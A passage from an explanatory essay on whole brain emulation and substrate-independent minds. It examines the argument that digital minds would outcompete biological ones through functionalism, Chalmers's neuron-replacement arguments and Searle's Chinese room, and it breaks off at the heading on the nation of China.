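# Substrate-independent minds, whole brain emulation and the argument that competition favours digital minds

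## The argument and the terms it uses

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology in which researchers would measure the structure and activity of an entire brain and use the measurements to build a computer model that works as the brain does. Nobody has come close to doing this for a human brain, or even a mouse brain. Some neuroscientists want such a model to study how perception and memory arise from the activity of cells. Others want to let a particular person's mind continue in a machine, which is called uploading.

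A few writers, among them the neuroscientist Randal Koene and the economist Robin Hanson, have added a claim about competition: minds on computers would have such advantages over minds in brains that they would displace them. As a list of premises, the argument looks like this:

1. A mind depends on the organisation of its parts and not on their material.
2. Researchers can measure that organisation in a brain and run it on a computer.
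3. Minds that run on computers have advantages over biological minds.
4. Nobody will stop the competition between the two.

The conclusion of the argument is that digital minds will prevail. Here, a digital mind is any mind that runs on a computer, whether it is an emulation or an AI not copied from a brain.

A process's substrate is the material and mechanism it runs on, such as neurons or silicon chips. Premise 1 is the claim of substrate independence, that the same mind could run on different substrates so long as the organisation stays the same. Koene (2012), in *A Window of Opportunity*, compares this to platform-independent code, which needs a computer to run on but not a particular make of computer. The comparison illustrates the claim but gives little reason to believe it. Defenders usually support the claim with functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of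 what it does (its causes, its effects and its links to other states).

Any software has most of the advantages in premise 3. People can copy it, back it up, run it faster on faster hardware and send it over a network. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, points out that a copy of a trained worker needs no childhood or schooling before it starts work. As for premise 4, Koene (2011), in *Embracing competitive developments*, holds that competition and natural selection operate everywhere and at every scale.

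So far this is a forecast, and someone could accept it with dread. Koene goes on to a practical conclusion, that people should become such minds. He thinks they have a greater stake in the survival of the patterns of their minds than in the survival of their DNA, and that they need to escape a makeup that evolution tuned to gene survival on Earth. He also thinks it urgent, since Koene doubts that the science, the money and the infrastructure for the project will necessarily still be there in 20, 40 or 60 years. The advice depends on two more premises:

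5. An emulation of a person's brain is the same person.
6. Emulations can hold their own against purpose-built AI, meaning AI systems that people design or train to do tasks and do not copy from a particular brain.

If premise 5 is false, uploading creates a successor, but the person who uploads does not survive as that successor. Carboncopies, the foundation that Koene chairs, itself lists personal identity and the "copy problem" among the key issues. If premise 6 is false, the person may well survive uploading, but uploads would also lose the competition.

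Koene's advice depends on premise 2, but the forecast does not. Purpose-built AIs are digital minds too, so digital minds could prevail even if nobody ever managed to scan a brain.

### Neurons, connections and computing speed

A neuron, or nerve cell, receives signals on branching fibres called dendrites and sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, along another fibre called the axon. A synapse is a junction where one neuron signals to another, usually by releasing chemicals that make the second neuron more or less likely to spike. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, 2008), the field's first full roadmap, puts the number of synaptic strengths at 100 trillion or more, which is over a thousand for each neuron.

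Koene treats spikes as the signals that matter because sensory information reaches the brain as spikes, and spikes drive the muscles, including the ones that produce speech. The order of spikes and the delays between them also affect how synapses store memories. He suggests that a model that predicted the timing of spikes well enough might already be a working emulator. Learning and memory depend on plasticity, which is lasting change in neurons and their connections. A model whose synapses could not change might respond as the original person would for a while, but it could not form new long-term memories.

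The connectome is the map of which neurons connect to which, down to single synapses. An emulation may need more than this map. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, describe the state of the brain's network in terms that include ion concentrations, receptor density and patterns of phosphorylation (chemical tags that alter what proteins do), most of which the connectome leaves out.

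Computing speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, where each operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. For a mouse, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate between 0.3 and 4 million FLOP/s per neuron, and around 10^14 for the whole brain. Koene's 2012 estimate for a human brain was 10^18 FLOP/s, a hundred times what the fastest supercomputers of that year could manage. The human brain is much larger, but the two estimates also assume different amounts of detail. Koene divided each neuron into 10,000 compartments, small stretches of cell that a modeller treats as electrical circuits. The mouse estimate covers models with five compartments per neuron, or with none. An estimate of the brain's computing power therefore means little without knowing how finely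 the model divides each neuron.

### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues, like Sandberg and Bostrom before them, distinguish simulation from emulation, though many people use the words as synonyms. A simulation matches a system's outputs, whether or not it reproduces their internal causes. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing the system's internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of detail.

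The roadmap also contains a mathematical version. Take a system whose state at time *t* is *x*(*t*). One rule, *f*, takes the inputs *I* and the present state and yields the next state. Another rule, *g*, turns the state into outputs *O*:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)),  *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

A second system, with its own rules *F* and *G*, simulates the first if it produces the same outputs, within some tolerance, from the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the first if, in addition, the states of the two systems can be paired one to one so that *F* is the same rule as *f*. The extra condition rules out a model that gives the right outputs only because someone tuned its output rule.

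No model could reproduce a brain's behaviour exactly, because even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny differences at the start grow until two runs have little in common. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard. Brains function despite being noisy, so if a model's errors are smaller than the brain's noise, the model will behave in a way the original might have.

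Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a large language model (a program that learns the statistical patterns of text and produces more of it) trained on a person's entire diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if it is asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would contain whatever trace the event had left, so it would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

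A diary contains too little information to specify a brain, and a much bigger diary would not obviously help. Sandberg and Bostrom consider a recording of everything a person senses and does over a lifetime, which they put at less than 2 × 10^14 bits. The brain has at least 10^14 synaptic strengths, so the recording supplies at most two bits for each. Those bits would also have to specify which neurons each synapse joins, out of some 10^22 possible pairings. This is a fairly strong reason to think that premise 2 requires measurements of the brain itself. The diary model might still compete well, because a simulation could do a person's job, and take it, without having any claim to be that person. The distinction therefore bears much more on premise 5 than on premise 3.

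Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons in the brain it represents. They also distinguish whether a model is an emulation from how good an emulation it is, since a model can have the right kind of inner workings and still predict the brain's behaviour badly.

Emulation appeals partly because it seems to require little understanding of the mind. Koene writes that an honest neuroscientist would have to admit that nobody understands how a mind recognises its own mother. He calls emulation the most conservative route because it copies the mind's operations without first explaining them. Hanson compares it to porting software, which means moving a program to a new kind of machine. A programmer can do this without knowing how the program works, provided he knows the language it is written in. The brain's "language" would be the behaviour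 of small units such as cells and synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom broadly agree, but add that in practice somebody still has to know which measurements are relevant and which behaviour of the finished model would count as a failure.

### Intelligence and consciousness

The word "mind" in premise 1 covers two things that may not always occur together. One is intelligence, the capacity to solve problems, learn and get things done. The other is phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, which means there is something it is like to be in a state, such as tasting coffee or having a headache. An observer can test for intelligence by setting tasks, but there is no agreed test for experience, at least in machines.

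Sandberg and Bostrom separate three achievements at the top of their scale of success, listing them side by side because it is not obvious how they relate. An emulation might fill a social role, for instance by doing every task in some normally human job. It might have the same kind of experiences as the original brain would have had. It might also be a continuation of the original person. They think the first requires no strong metaphysical assumptions, while the second assumes that quite different physical things can have the same mental state. They set all three aside and devote the roadmap to more technical targets, and Zanichelli and colleagues likewise leave consciousness out of theirs.

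Hanson spends only a couple of sentences on whether an upload feels anything. He expects some people to doubt it, but many to believe it, because an upload has to act like the original brain and so has to act as if it feels. That may be enough for an economist, since employers hire on performance. It is also enough for the forecast, because premises 3 and 4 concern what digital minds can do. Machines with no experiences could outwork and outnumber human beings, whether or not anyone should want that outcome.

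Koene's advice assumes much more than the forecast, which requires only that intelligence not depend on biological material. The advice also requires that consciousness not depend on it, because Koene grounds the advice in people's interest in "specific future experiences", and an emulation that experienced nothing would have no such future. Evidence for the claim about intelligence, such as a machine that does well at some task, is not yet evidence for the claim about consciousness.

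### Where the argument came from

Most of the argument already appears in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, an essay by the roboticist Hans Moravec (1978). Moravec supposed that machines able to think as well as people would begin to appear in about ten years, which did not happen. Such machines would cost far less than people to produce and maintain. Societies with more of them would expand faster, above all in space, until the ratio of people to machines approached zero. Moravec was cheerful about this, since the machines would inherit human culture. He offered "the egomaniacs among us" a way to keep up. A surgeon, probably a robot, would write a program that simulated a clump of about 100 neurons and connect it to the patient's brain. The patient, awake throughout, would press a button to switch between the clump and the program. Once the patient was satisfied,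 the surgeon would remove the clump and go on to the next. A mind in a machine could then think a thousand times faster, make backups and travel by radio. It could also take on other people's memories and skills, and Moravec expected the temptation to do so to erode individuality. The rivals in his essay are purpose-built machines, so premise 6 was open to doubt from the beginning, and premise 5 was only slightly less so.

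In 1994 Hanson proposed a different order of events. He supposed that designing a human-level AI from scratch would be harder than copying a brain, so uploads would arrive first and transform the labour market before any AI matched their ability. The name "whole brain emulation" came later. Koene says in *hello, world!* that he and a few other pioneers introduced it around 2000. In May 2007 he and Hanson took part in an Oxford workshop on what an emulation would require, which led to Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap the following year. The workshop left out economics and philosophy. Koene wrote about the philosophy himself, under the heading "substrate-independent minds", and treated brain emulation as one of six technical routes to them. His 2011 paper was the extended abstract for a chapter in the 2012 collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, and that chapter is the main source for the evolutionary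 form of the argument. The field has stayed small. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on brain emulation.

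## Why a mind might not depend on its material

Most people who think a mind could run on a computer accept functionalism, multiple realisation and computationalism. These views fit together well enough that an argument for one can be mistaken for an argument for all three. But they are separate views, and some philosophers accept only functionalism.

### Functionalism, multiple realisation and computationalism

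Functionalism defines mental states by what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates this with a deliberately simple account of pain. Bodily injury tends to cause pain, which produces a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire for the pain to stop, some anxiety, and wincing or moaning unless a stronger desire prevents them. On this account, any state that plays this role in a creature is that creature's pain. That state might be activity in a certain type of nerve fibre in humans and something else entirely in Martians.

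Functionalism defines a mental state partly by its links to other mental states, while behaviourism, an older view, tried to define mental states by behaviour alone. A behaviourist might say that believing it will rain is a disposition to take an umbrella. But someone who enjoys singing in the rain may believe it will rain and leave the umbrella at home, and a good actor can wince without being in pain. Functionalists can handle both cases because they take into account what else the person believes and wants. Functionalism doesn't rule out souls. A non-physical state that played the role of pain would be pain, although most functionalists doubt that anything non-physical could play that role.

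Multiple realisation is the claim that one kind of mental state can occur in physically different systems. Functionalism allows this but doesn't guarantee it, because a role may be so demanding that only one kind of thing can fill it. The philosopher Rosa Cao (2022) defends roughly that position in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*. She accepts that function is what matters but argues that the brain's functions leave very little choice of material. In one of her examples, the brain's greyish pink colour contributes nothing to how it works, yet plausibly no set of green materials could do everything a brain does.

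Computationalism adds that the organisation that matters is computational, so running the right program is enough. Hilary Putnam, one of the first functionalists, combined the two views from the start. He described a mind by a table of instructions that specify, for each state and input, the machine's next state and output, or their probabilities. He later doubted this picture. Someone can accept multiple realisation and still reject computationalism. An artificial heart made of plastic and metal pumps blood, but a computer running a model of a heart does not. If mental states are like pumping in this respect, several materials might support them, but no program would be enough.

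Substrate independence is a more modest claim than its name suggests. It allows that a mind needs some substrate, just as a program needs a machine to run it, and that some substrates won't work. Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, point out that nobody can make a cup out of air or a hard drive out of cheese. They reserve "substrate independent" for a property that any material could have, and call everything between that and complete dependence "substrate flexible". In their vocabulary, Koene and his allies defend a high degree of flexibility. Pober and Schwitzgebel also note that the degree depends on how specifically the property is defined. Many more materials will do for a corkscrew than for a moulded plastic corkscrew of one particular shape. In the same way, "having a mind" may allow more materials than "having a human mind".

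*Substrate Independence 101*, an advocate's essay from the transhumanist think tank IEET (Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), also cautions that the claim concerns minds in general. It does not imply that a particular person could move from one computer to another and survive.

### Putnam's argument

Putnam's case for functionalism started from the variety of creatures that seem to have minds. Applied to the question of material, it runs as follows:

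1. Creatures with very different brains can be in the same kind of mental state, such as pain.
2. If they can, that kind of mental state is not identical with any one kind of physical state.
3. What these creatures have in common is the part that the state plays in them.

Putnam argued that a state is pain because of the role it plays, so another material could in principle support it. His opponents, the identity theorists, held that each type of mental state is a type of brain state. If pain were just activity in certain human nerve fibres, a creature without those fibres could not be in pain, even if it behaved as if it were. Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that psychological states have different physical bases in different creatures.

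The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* calls this the most controversial step. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale, whose objection Cao describes, suspect that it depends on comparing minds loosely and brains strictly. An octopus's brain and a human brain have a good deal in common if one describes them as loosely as people usually talk about "pain". They differ when described in detail, but the pains probably do too, since an octopus's pain is unlikely to have exactly the effects of a human pain. So one doesn't find the same mental state in clearly different brains at either level of detail.

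Cao argues that a machine's ability to give the same answer in many forms doesn't show that the process behind the answer could run in many materials. A chess program, for example, can display its move on a screen, speak it aloud or push a piece across a board, and it is the same move each time. She doubts that a whole mind could be reproduced in other materials, but she is agnostic or even optimistic about narrow abilities, because they depend on far fewer of the brain's properties. The forecast that digital minds will prevail might require only a large enough collection of narrow abilities.

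Even if octopuses and people share the mental state of pain, both have nervous systems made of living cells. Philosophers invented the silicon Martians and androids in this literature, and whether such creatures could be in pain is the question at issue. Putnam's argument is a decent reason to stop assuming that minds require human brains, but a much weaker reason to think that a computer could have a mind.

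### The argument from computable physics

A different argument starts from physics and needs no theory of what mental states are:

1. The brain is a physical system and obeys physical laws.
2. A computer can calculate what any system that obeys those laws will do, to whatever precision the task requires.
3. So a computer with enough speed and memory can reproduce the behaviour of a brain.

A brain is computable in the same sense as a liver or a kidney, in that somebody could build a model that predicts what it will do, though the brain requires more computing. IEET's essay makes this comparison to reject a reading that critics often give the argument, that the brain is a kind of computer with neurons as its logic gates. Someone can therefore accept the argument while rejecting both computationalism and functionalism.

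The laws don't have to be deterministic. If they give only probabilities, a program can draw random numbers with the same probabilities. Chaos isn't an obstacle either if the model only has to behave as the original might have, which is Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard.

A larger difficulty is that the argument allows "whatever precision the task requires" without limiting the size of the machine. Cao points out that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computing. If a brain's behaviour depended on molecules in that much detail, the program would exist in principle, but there might never be a computer able to run it in the time and space available.

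The argument from physics also covers only behaviour. A model of a rainstorm can predict every drop without making anything wet. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) explains the difference using organisational invariants, which are properties shared by any two systems whose parts have the same pattern of causes and effects. Being a computer is an organisational invariant, since a simulated computer really does compute, but being wet is not. Intelligence seems to be one too, because a model of a person proving a theorem produces a proof. Experience might be like wetness instead, and the argument doesn't rule that out. It therefore gives fairly good support to the forecast, which concerns performance, but very little to Koene's advice.

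The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose denies that a computer could reproduce even the performance of a human mind. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and later work, he relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. The theorem concerns fixed sets of rules for proving statements of basic arithmetic. Gödel showed that if such a set is consistent, meaning that it never leads to a contradiction, one can construct a true statement that the rules cannot prove. Penrose argues that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true. If so, no set of rules, and therefore no computer program, captures everything the mathematician can do. He concludes that the brain must exploit some physical process that no computer can calculate, and he looks for it in quantum physics.

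The usual reply is that mathematicians can tell that the statement is true only if they can tell that the rules are consistent, and nobody could just see that for rules complicated enough to describe everything in a mathematician's head. Mathematicians also make mistakes and contradict themselves, and Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent a program from reasoning as fallibly as they do. As for the physics, Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, finds little evidence that neurons do anything uncomputable. If Penrose were right, ordinary computers could not match human thought, but an artificial device that used the same physical process still might.

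### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers's 1995 paper tries to get from organisation to experience. He describes a system's functional organisation by listing its parts, the states each part can be in, and the way each part's next state depends on the earlier states of all the parts and on inputs from outside. The list doesn't say what the parts are. His claim is that if a conscious system and some other system have the same functional organisation, at a fine enough grain, and are in matching states, they have exactly the same experiences. (The states have to match because a sleeping twin has no share in his brother's waking experiences.)

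"Qualia" is the philosophers' word for the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. The fading qualia argument is a reductio, meaning that it assumes the opposite of what it wants to prove and looks for trouble:

1. Suppose that a silicon system with the same organisation as a conscious person had no experience.
2. One could get from the person to that system by replacing one neuron at a time, keeping the organisation the same throughout.
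3. Along the way, experience would either vanish at a single step or fade gradually.
4. Neither of these is plausible.

If all that is right, the silicon system has experience after all.

Suppose the person is at a basketball game with a headache, watching players in bright red and yellow. Someone replaces one neuron with a chip that responds to every input just as the neuron did. Converters turn incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, and turn the chip's results back into electrical and chemical signals. Next, someone replaces a neighbouring neuron. The two chips can exchange digital signals directly, so they no longer need converters between them. The patch of silicon grows, with biochemical signals only at its edges, until no neurons remain. If the brain's other cells turn out to matter, chips replace those as well. Because each chip does what the cell it replaced did,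 the person says and does exactly what they would have without the replacements.

If experience could vanish at a single step, replacing one particular neuron would switch off a whole field of experience, and swapping it back and forth would turn the experience on and off. One could also replace that neuron bit by bit, until the presence of the experience depended on a few molecules. Chalmers objects that no known fundamental law contains such a jump, and that any place for the jump would be arbitrary.

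If experience fades instead, someone about halfway along, whom Chalmers calls Joe, must have only faint experiences. Where the original person saw bright red, Joe sees a tepid pink. He hears the crowd's roar as a distant rumble and feels his headache as a very mild twinge. Yet he exclaims over the vivid uniforms and complains about the noise. He means what he says, because his brain functions just as the original did and, if judgements depend on how the brain functions, he judges that his experience is vivid. Joe is rational and attentive but wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing.

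John Searle, a critic of functionalism, had imagined a more horrible case, in which a patient whose neurons are being replaced with silicon realises he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in such a patient could account for the realisation. The remaining neurons are doing what they always did, and Searle would hardly say that the silicon had produced the new thought. If the belief appeared without any change in the brain's processing, it would not depend on the brain.

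This leaves open whether the silicon system has the same experiences as the person or merely some experiences. It might see blue where the person sees red. The people in between could then see intermediate colours and be right about every contrast they noticed, so they wouldn't be mistaken about their experiences as Joe is. Chalmers addresses this possibility with the dancing qualia argument. He divides the change from the person who sees red to the system that sees blue into ten equal stages. Nobody can get from red to blue in ten unnoticeable steps, so at least one stage must make a noticeable difference. He then imagines building the silicon circuit for that tenth of the brain, installing it in the person's head as a backup, and adding a switch between it and the matching neurons. Each flip of the switch changes the person's experience of an apple on the desk from red to blue or back again.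 But the flip leaves the brain's organisation the same, so the person notices nothing. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than Joe's case.

Chalmers admits that the argument has gaps. It cannot rule out very slight differences in experience, such as between one shade of a colour and the next. It also doesn't apply directly to a system that runs much faster or slower than a brain, because nobody could swap circuits between the two, though he thinks it would be arbitrary if speed alone altered experience. The conclusion is only that organisation fixes experience as a matter of natural law, not that experience is nothing more than organisation, so a dualist could accept it.

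### Whether experience could fade unnoticed

One can object that the set-up guarantees that Joe notices nothing. Chalmers imagines installing the switch and says that the person's report of a constant red would be evidence that is hard to dispute, though not proof. But the person would give the same report whether or not the colour changed, so the report can't count for either side. The support for his argument comes from the general observation that rational people in working order are mostly right about their own experience.

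People with Anton syndrome, who have gone blind but insist that they can see, seem to be exceptions. Chalmers answers that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not. *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025) reports Ned Block's objection that the processes by which Joe examines his own experience are misfiring completely, and that calling him healthy merely because he functions like the original begs the question. Mogensen thinks this objection exposes a real weakness in Chalmers's argument, although he also finds Joe's situation bizarre and wouldn't be surprised if somebody repaired the argument.

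The dancing qualia argument has a similar problem. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, describes a case in which the signals passing from the back of the brain to the front stay exactly the same. He sees nothing absurd in the idea that introspection would then miss a real change in experience. Mogensen notes that Chalmers now regards fading qualia as the stronger of his two arguments.

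Chalmers replies that the molecules in a brain change all the time while the brain goes on functioning normally. If experience could change without any change in function, everyone's experience of colour might be changing right now without their noticing. It seems to me that anyone who accepts unnoticed changes needs to answer this argument. It is a good argument against tying experience to the exact atoms in a brain, but a weaker one against tying it to living neurons, because neurons remain neurons while their molecules are replaced.

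Mogensen denies that experience must either vanish suddenly or fade. Suppose admirers of a bronze statue of Aristotle replace it with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some stage there is no fact of the matter about whether it is still a bronze statue of Aristotle, but it is never a bronze statue of anybody else. Suppose also that a conscious experience is a certain pattern of activity in a brain. As silicon replaces neurons, it becomes less and less clear that the thing in Joe's head counts as a brain. It is then indeterminate whether Joe has his original vivid experience of the game, and he definitely has no other experience of it, such as a duller one. So nobody who is definitely conscious is badly wrong about what they are experiencing.

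This works only if consciousness can have borderline cases, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, deny. Experience must also be holistic, meaning that the parts of the brain's overall pattern produce no experience on their own. Suppose the surgeons replace all the neurons that deal with vision, and only those. If the rest of the brain could support hearing and pain by itself, Joe would have those experiences but lack vision and fail to notice, which is the kind of mistake Chalmers finds incredible. Mogensen has probably shown that someone who already thinks experience requires a brain can reject the replacement argument without absurdity, but that is far from showing that experience does require a brain.

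### Whether anything but a neuron could do a neuron's work

Cao objects to an earlier step in the argument. She doubts that silicon could have the same organisation as a brain, though she does not dispute here that the same organisation would bring the same experience.

Replacing a neuron with a chip would be harder than the thought experiment makes it sound, because real neurons do much more than take in signals and send out spikes. Nitric oxide, a gas, passes through cell membranes and alters the insides of neighbouring cells without any synapse. Astrocytes, star-shaped cells that surround the neurons, help to regulate synapses. ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also serves as a signal between them, so the brain's energy supply cannot be neatly separated from its information processing. Cao also counts a neuron's changes to itself among its outputs, since they affect how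 it will respond later, so a long-term replacement would need plasticity too. Cao suspects that a replacement able to do all of this would be very like a neuron.

Chalmers answers such objections by saying that if silicon cannot duplicate the organisation of a brain, silicon systems are irrelevant to his principle. This protects the principle but makes it less useful, because someone who hopes to upload needs that organisation to be possible on a computer. Chalmers acknowledges in *Mind Uploading* that he is assuming this.

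A better reply is that the copy doesn't have to be perfect. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers wrote that for duplicating cognitive capacities "a close approximation is as good as the real thing". Like Sandberg and Bostrom, he appeals to the random noise in biological systems. Peter Godfrey-Smith discusses the passage, and a comment on the forum page *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument (Andreas Mogensen)* reproduces it. The reply seems right for capacities, but it is less clear that an approximation also keeps the experience, because the replacement argument assumes that the organisation never changes.

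Some of the difficulty arises only when a brain is partly replaced. A chip among living cells would have to release real nitric oxide. A complete emulation also models the cells that respond to the gas, so it could represent the gas's concentration as a number. This helps the case for emulation more than it helps Chalmers, whose argument depends on partly replaced brains. He does say that gradual replacement must be possible between some systems, and that it would be arbitrary if his principle held only for those.

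Pober and Schwitzgebel concede that Cao, Block and Godfrey-Smith have shown that a silicon chip probably could not do everything a neuron does. They reply that this bears only on humanlike consciousness, and offer a separate argument for consciousness of other kinds. Even if only one technological civilisation arises for every billion galaxies, far below the usual estimates, the observable universe would produce about a thousand of them, and their chemistry would probably vary. It would be a strange coincidence if only the species built like us were conscious. I find this fairly persuasive about aliens, but it has little bearing on computer chips, about which the two disagree with each other. It also doesn't answer the objection to uploading. Premise 1 is that the *same* mind could run on another substrate, and a conscious machine with thoroughly alien experiences would not continue anyone's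 mind.

### How closely the organisation has to match

Much of this disagreement is about grain, the level of detail at which two systems must have the same organisation. At a very coarse level, a brain is just two hemispheres that affect each other, and many other things also consist of two interacting parts. Chalmers requires a level fine enough to determine how the system would behave in any situation. He expects the level of neurons to be sufficient and allows that a coarser level might be too.

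If a mind depends only on organisation at the level of neurons, and not on finer detail, substrate independence is easy to satisfy, perhaps too easy. A huge population of people with radios, each doing the work of one neuron, would then have the organisation of a brain. Block thought it bizarre that such a crowd could have an experience of its own. Chalmers accepts that it would, and remarks that it is no less surprising for experience to arise from 10^11 neurons.

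At a very fine grain, by contrast, two systems must match molecule by molecule. We can then safely say that they have the same experiences, but only another brain is likely to qualify. Cao acknowledges that functionalism at this grain ends up close to the view that minds must be biological. Mazviita Chirimuuta, whom she quotes, hopes for a level in between. Living things keep working while their materials constantly change, so the patterns that matter may show up only at that level, as the spiral of a tornado does amid the swirling air. Cao would like such descriptions to exist but doubts that different materials could share many of them.

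The replacement argument can't be used to choose between these levels, because it assumes that each new part does everything relevant that the old part did. If the relevant things are spikes and their timing, the sort of model that Koene proposed might be enough. If they include the chemistry inside each cell, a computer could reproduce every spike for an hour and still lack the organisation that Chalmers's argument is about.

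## Whether a simulated mind is a mind

Suppose the chemistry turns out to be manageable, and somebody builds a computer model of a brain that is accurate in every respect that affects behaviour. Some philosophers and neuroscientists would still deny that the model had a mind. They don't predict that it would make mistakes or sound mechanical. It would argue, joke and complain of headaches just as the original person would have, and an employer would have no reason to prefer the original. Their objections therefore threaten Koene's advice far more than the forecast. (In this debate "simulation" usually covers any computer model of a brain, including one accurate enough to count as an emulation.)

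### The Chinese room

Searle (1980) made the best-known objection in *Minds, brains, and programs*, where he attacked what he called "strong AI", the view that a computer running the right program literally understands things. His main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. A reader can tell, without being told, that he didn't eat it, and Schank's program could draw the same sort of conclusion.

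Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is locked in a room. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. He follows the rules and hands back Chinese symbols. Unknown to him, the batches contain background information, a story and some questions, and the symbols he hands back are answers. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English. To the people outside, his answers in both languages look equally good, but he understands only the English stories. Yet in the Chinese case he has done everything that a computer would do if it ran the rules as a program.

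The argument behind the example is short:

1. A program is purely formal, which means that it deals with symbols only by their shapes.
2. Mental states have contents. The belief that it is raining, for instance, is about the weather.
3. Handling symbols by their shapes is not enough to give them contents.
4. So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

Searle accepts multiple realisation but rejects computationalism. He thinks brains are machines that think. He allows that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours could think, and that Martians with a different chemistry might too. He denies only that anything could think just because it runs a certain program.

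He applies the conclusion to pain and love as well as to understanding, so he denies that an emulation would understand or experience anything. The room example supports only the claim about understanding. The man in the room is conscious throughout, and the example gives no evidence about whether the room itself has feelings.

### Water pipes, and the system as a whole

Schank's program was nothing like a brain. The brain simulator reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley and MIT, is the version that matters for uploading. In this version, the program reproduces the actual sequence of neuron firings in a native Chinese speaker reading the story. If this machine doesn't understand Chinese, the reply goes, there is no reason to think the speaker does.

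Searle answers with a version of the room in which the man operates a huge set of water pipes, following rules that tell him which valves to open and close. Each connection corresponds to a synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain, and after the right "firings" the answers come out at the far end. The man doesn't understand Chinese, and it seems absurd to say that the pipes do. Searle concludes that the model copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to cause mental states.

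But the man is only one part of the system, and defenders of the systems reply hold that the whole system of man, rules and paper or pipes understands Chinese. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker understands Chinese either. Searle responds by having the man memorise everything and do all the work in his head. The entire system is now inside him, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese, and Searle infers that nothing in him does.

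That inference is shaky. Suppose somebody who has never heard of chess memorises a chess program as a set of rules for rearranging digits. He could beat a strong player by following the rules, without knowing that he was playing a game, and it would be odd to insist that nothing in him was working out chess moves. Searle considers the possibility of two subsystems in one head, but objects that the English one knows that the stories are about restaurants, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. His opponents deny this about the Chinese subsystem, so he needs an argument for it. He replies that they too assume what they need to prove, and he has a point, because correct answers don't prove that the system understands. Searle's example shows that someone can carry out a program without understanding what it is about, but he needs the stronger claim that nothing else in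 the system understands.

The memorised version is also hard to imagine properly. Koene's estimate for a human brain was 10^18 operations a second. A man who performed one operation a second would need about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe, to get through one second of a Chinese speaker's thinking. We have little reason to be very confident about what would or wouldn't be going on in him.

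The robot reply tries to supply the missing contents by connecting the computer to a camera and mechanical limbs, so that its symbols are linked to real hamburgers. Searle responds by imagining the man inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, but he doesn't know that, and they mean no more to him than before. The case for contents might be stronger for an emulation than for Schank's program, since its states would derive from the brain of someone who had seen and eaten hamburgers. Whether this history is enough depends on what gives thoughts their contents, which philosophers disagree about.

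### Storms and calculators

Searle also argues that we have no more reason to expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand than to expect a simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched. Simulating lactation doesn't produce milk either.

Some simulations do produce the real thing, though. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, contrast a simulated hurricane with software that simulates the logic gates of a desktop calculator. If someone types 2 + 2 into the software and gets 4, the software has actually done the sum. Both simulations keep the mathematical relations and leave out the original material. A hurricane needs wind and water to be a hurricane, but a calculator can still calculate without its plastic case or original circuits.

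The simulated calculator wouldn't much trouble Searle. He grants that his desk adding machine has "calculating capacities", but says it doesn't understand that "4" means four, and that its users supply the meaning. On his view, a simulated calculator does a calculator's job but understands nothing, and neither does a simulated brain.

Intelligence seems to be like the calculator, as the earlier example of a simulated proof showed, and experience may be like the storm. Understanding is harder to classify. If understanding a story consists in drawing the right inferences from it and connecting it with other things one knows, a perfect simulation would understand. If it also requires some felt grasp of the meaning, then whether a simulation understands depends on whether it has experiences. Neither comparison can settle that, because choosing between them requires already knowing whether experience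 depends on the material a mind is made of.

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, try to get past this exchange. They point out that simulated water may not wet the computer but can still make a simulated body float. Similarly, a simulated brain is not a biological duplicate of a brain, but it may have the same causal organisation. They prove that if consciousness depends only on a system's own causal organisation, any simulation with the same organisation has the same consciousness. They acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from their definitions. The proof is useful because critics must then specify what the simulation lacks, and "it is only a simulation" doesn't do that. But the proof doesn't support its own premise, and a critic could fairly ask Kanai and Ma to show that causal organisation is sufficient for consciousness.

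### The nation of China

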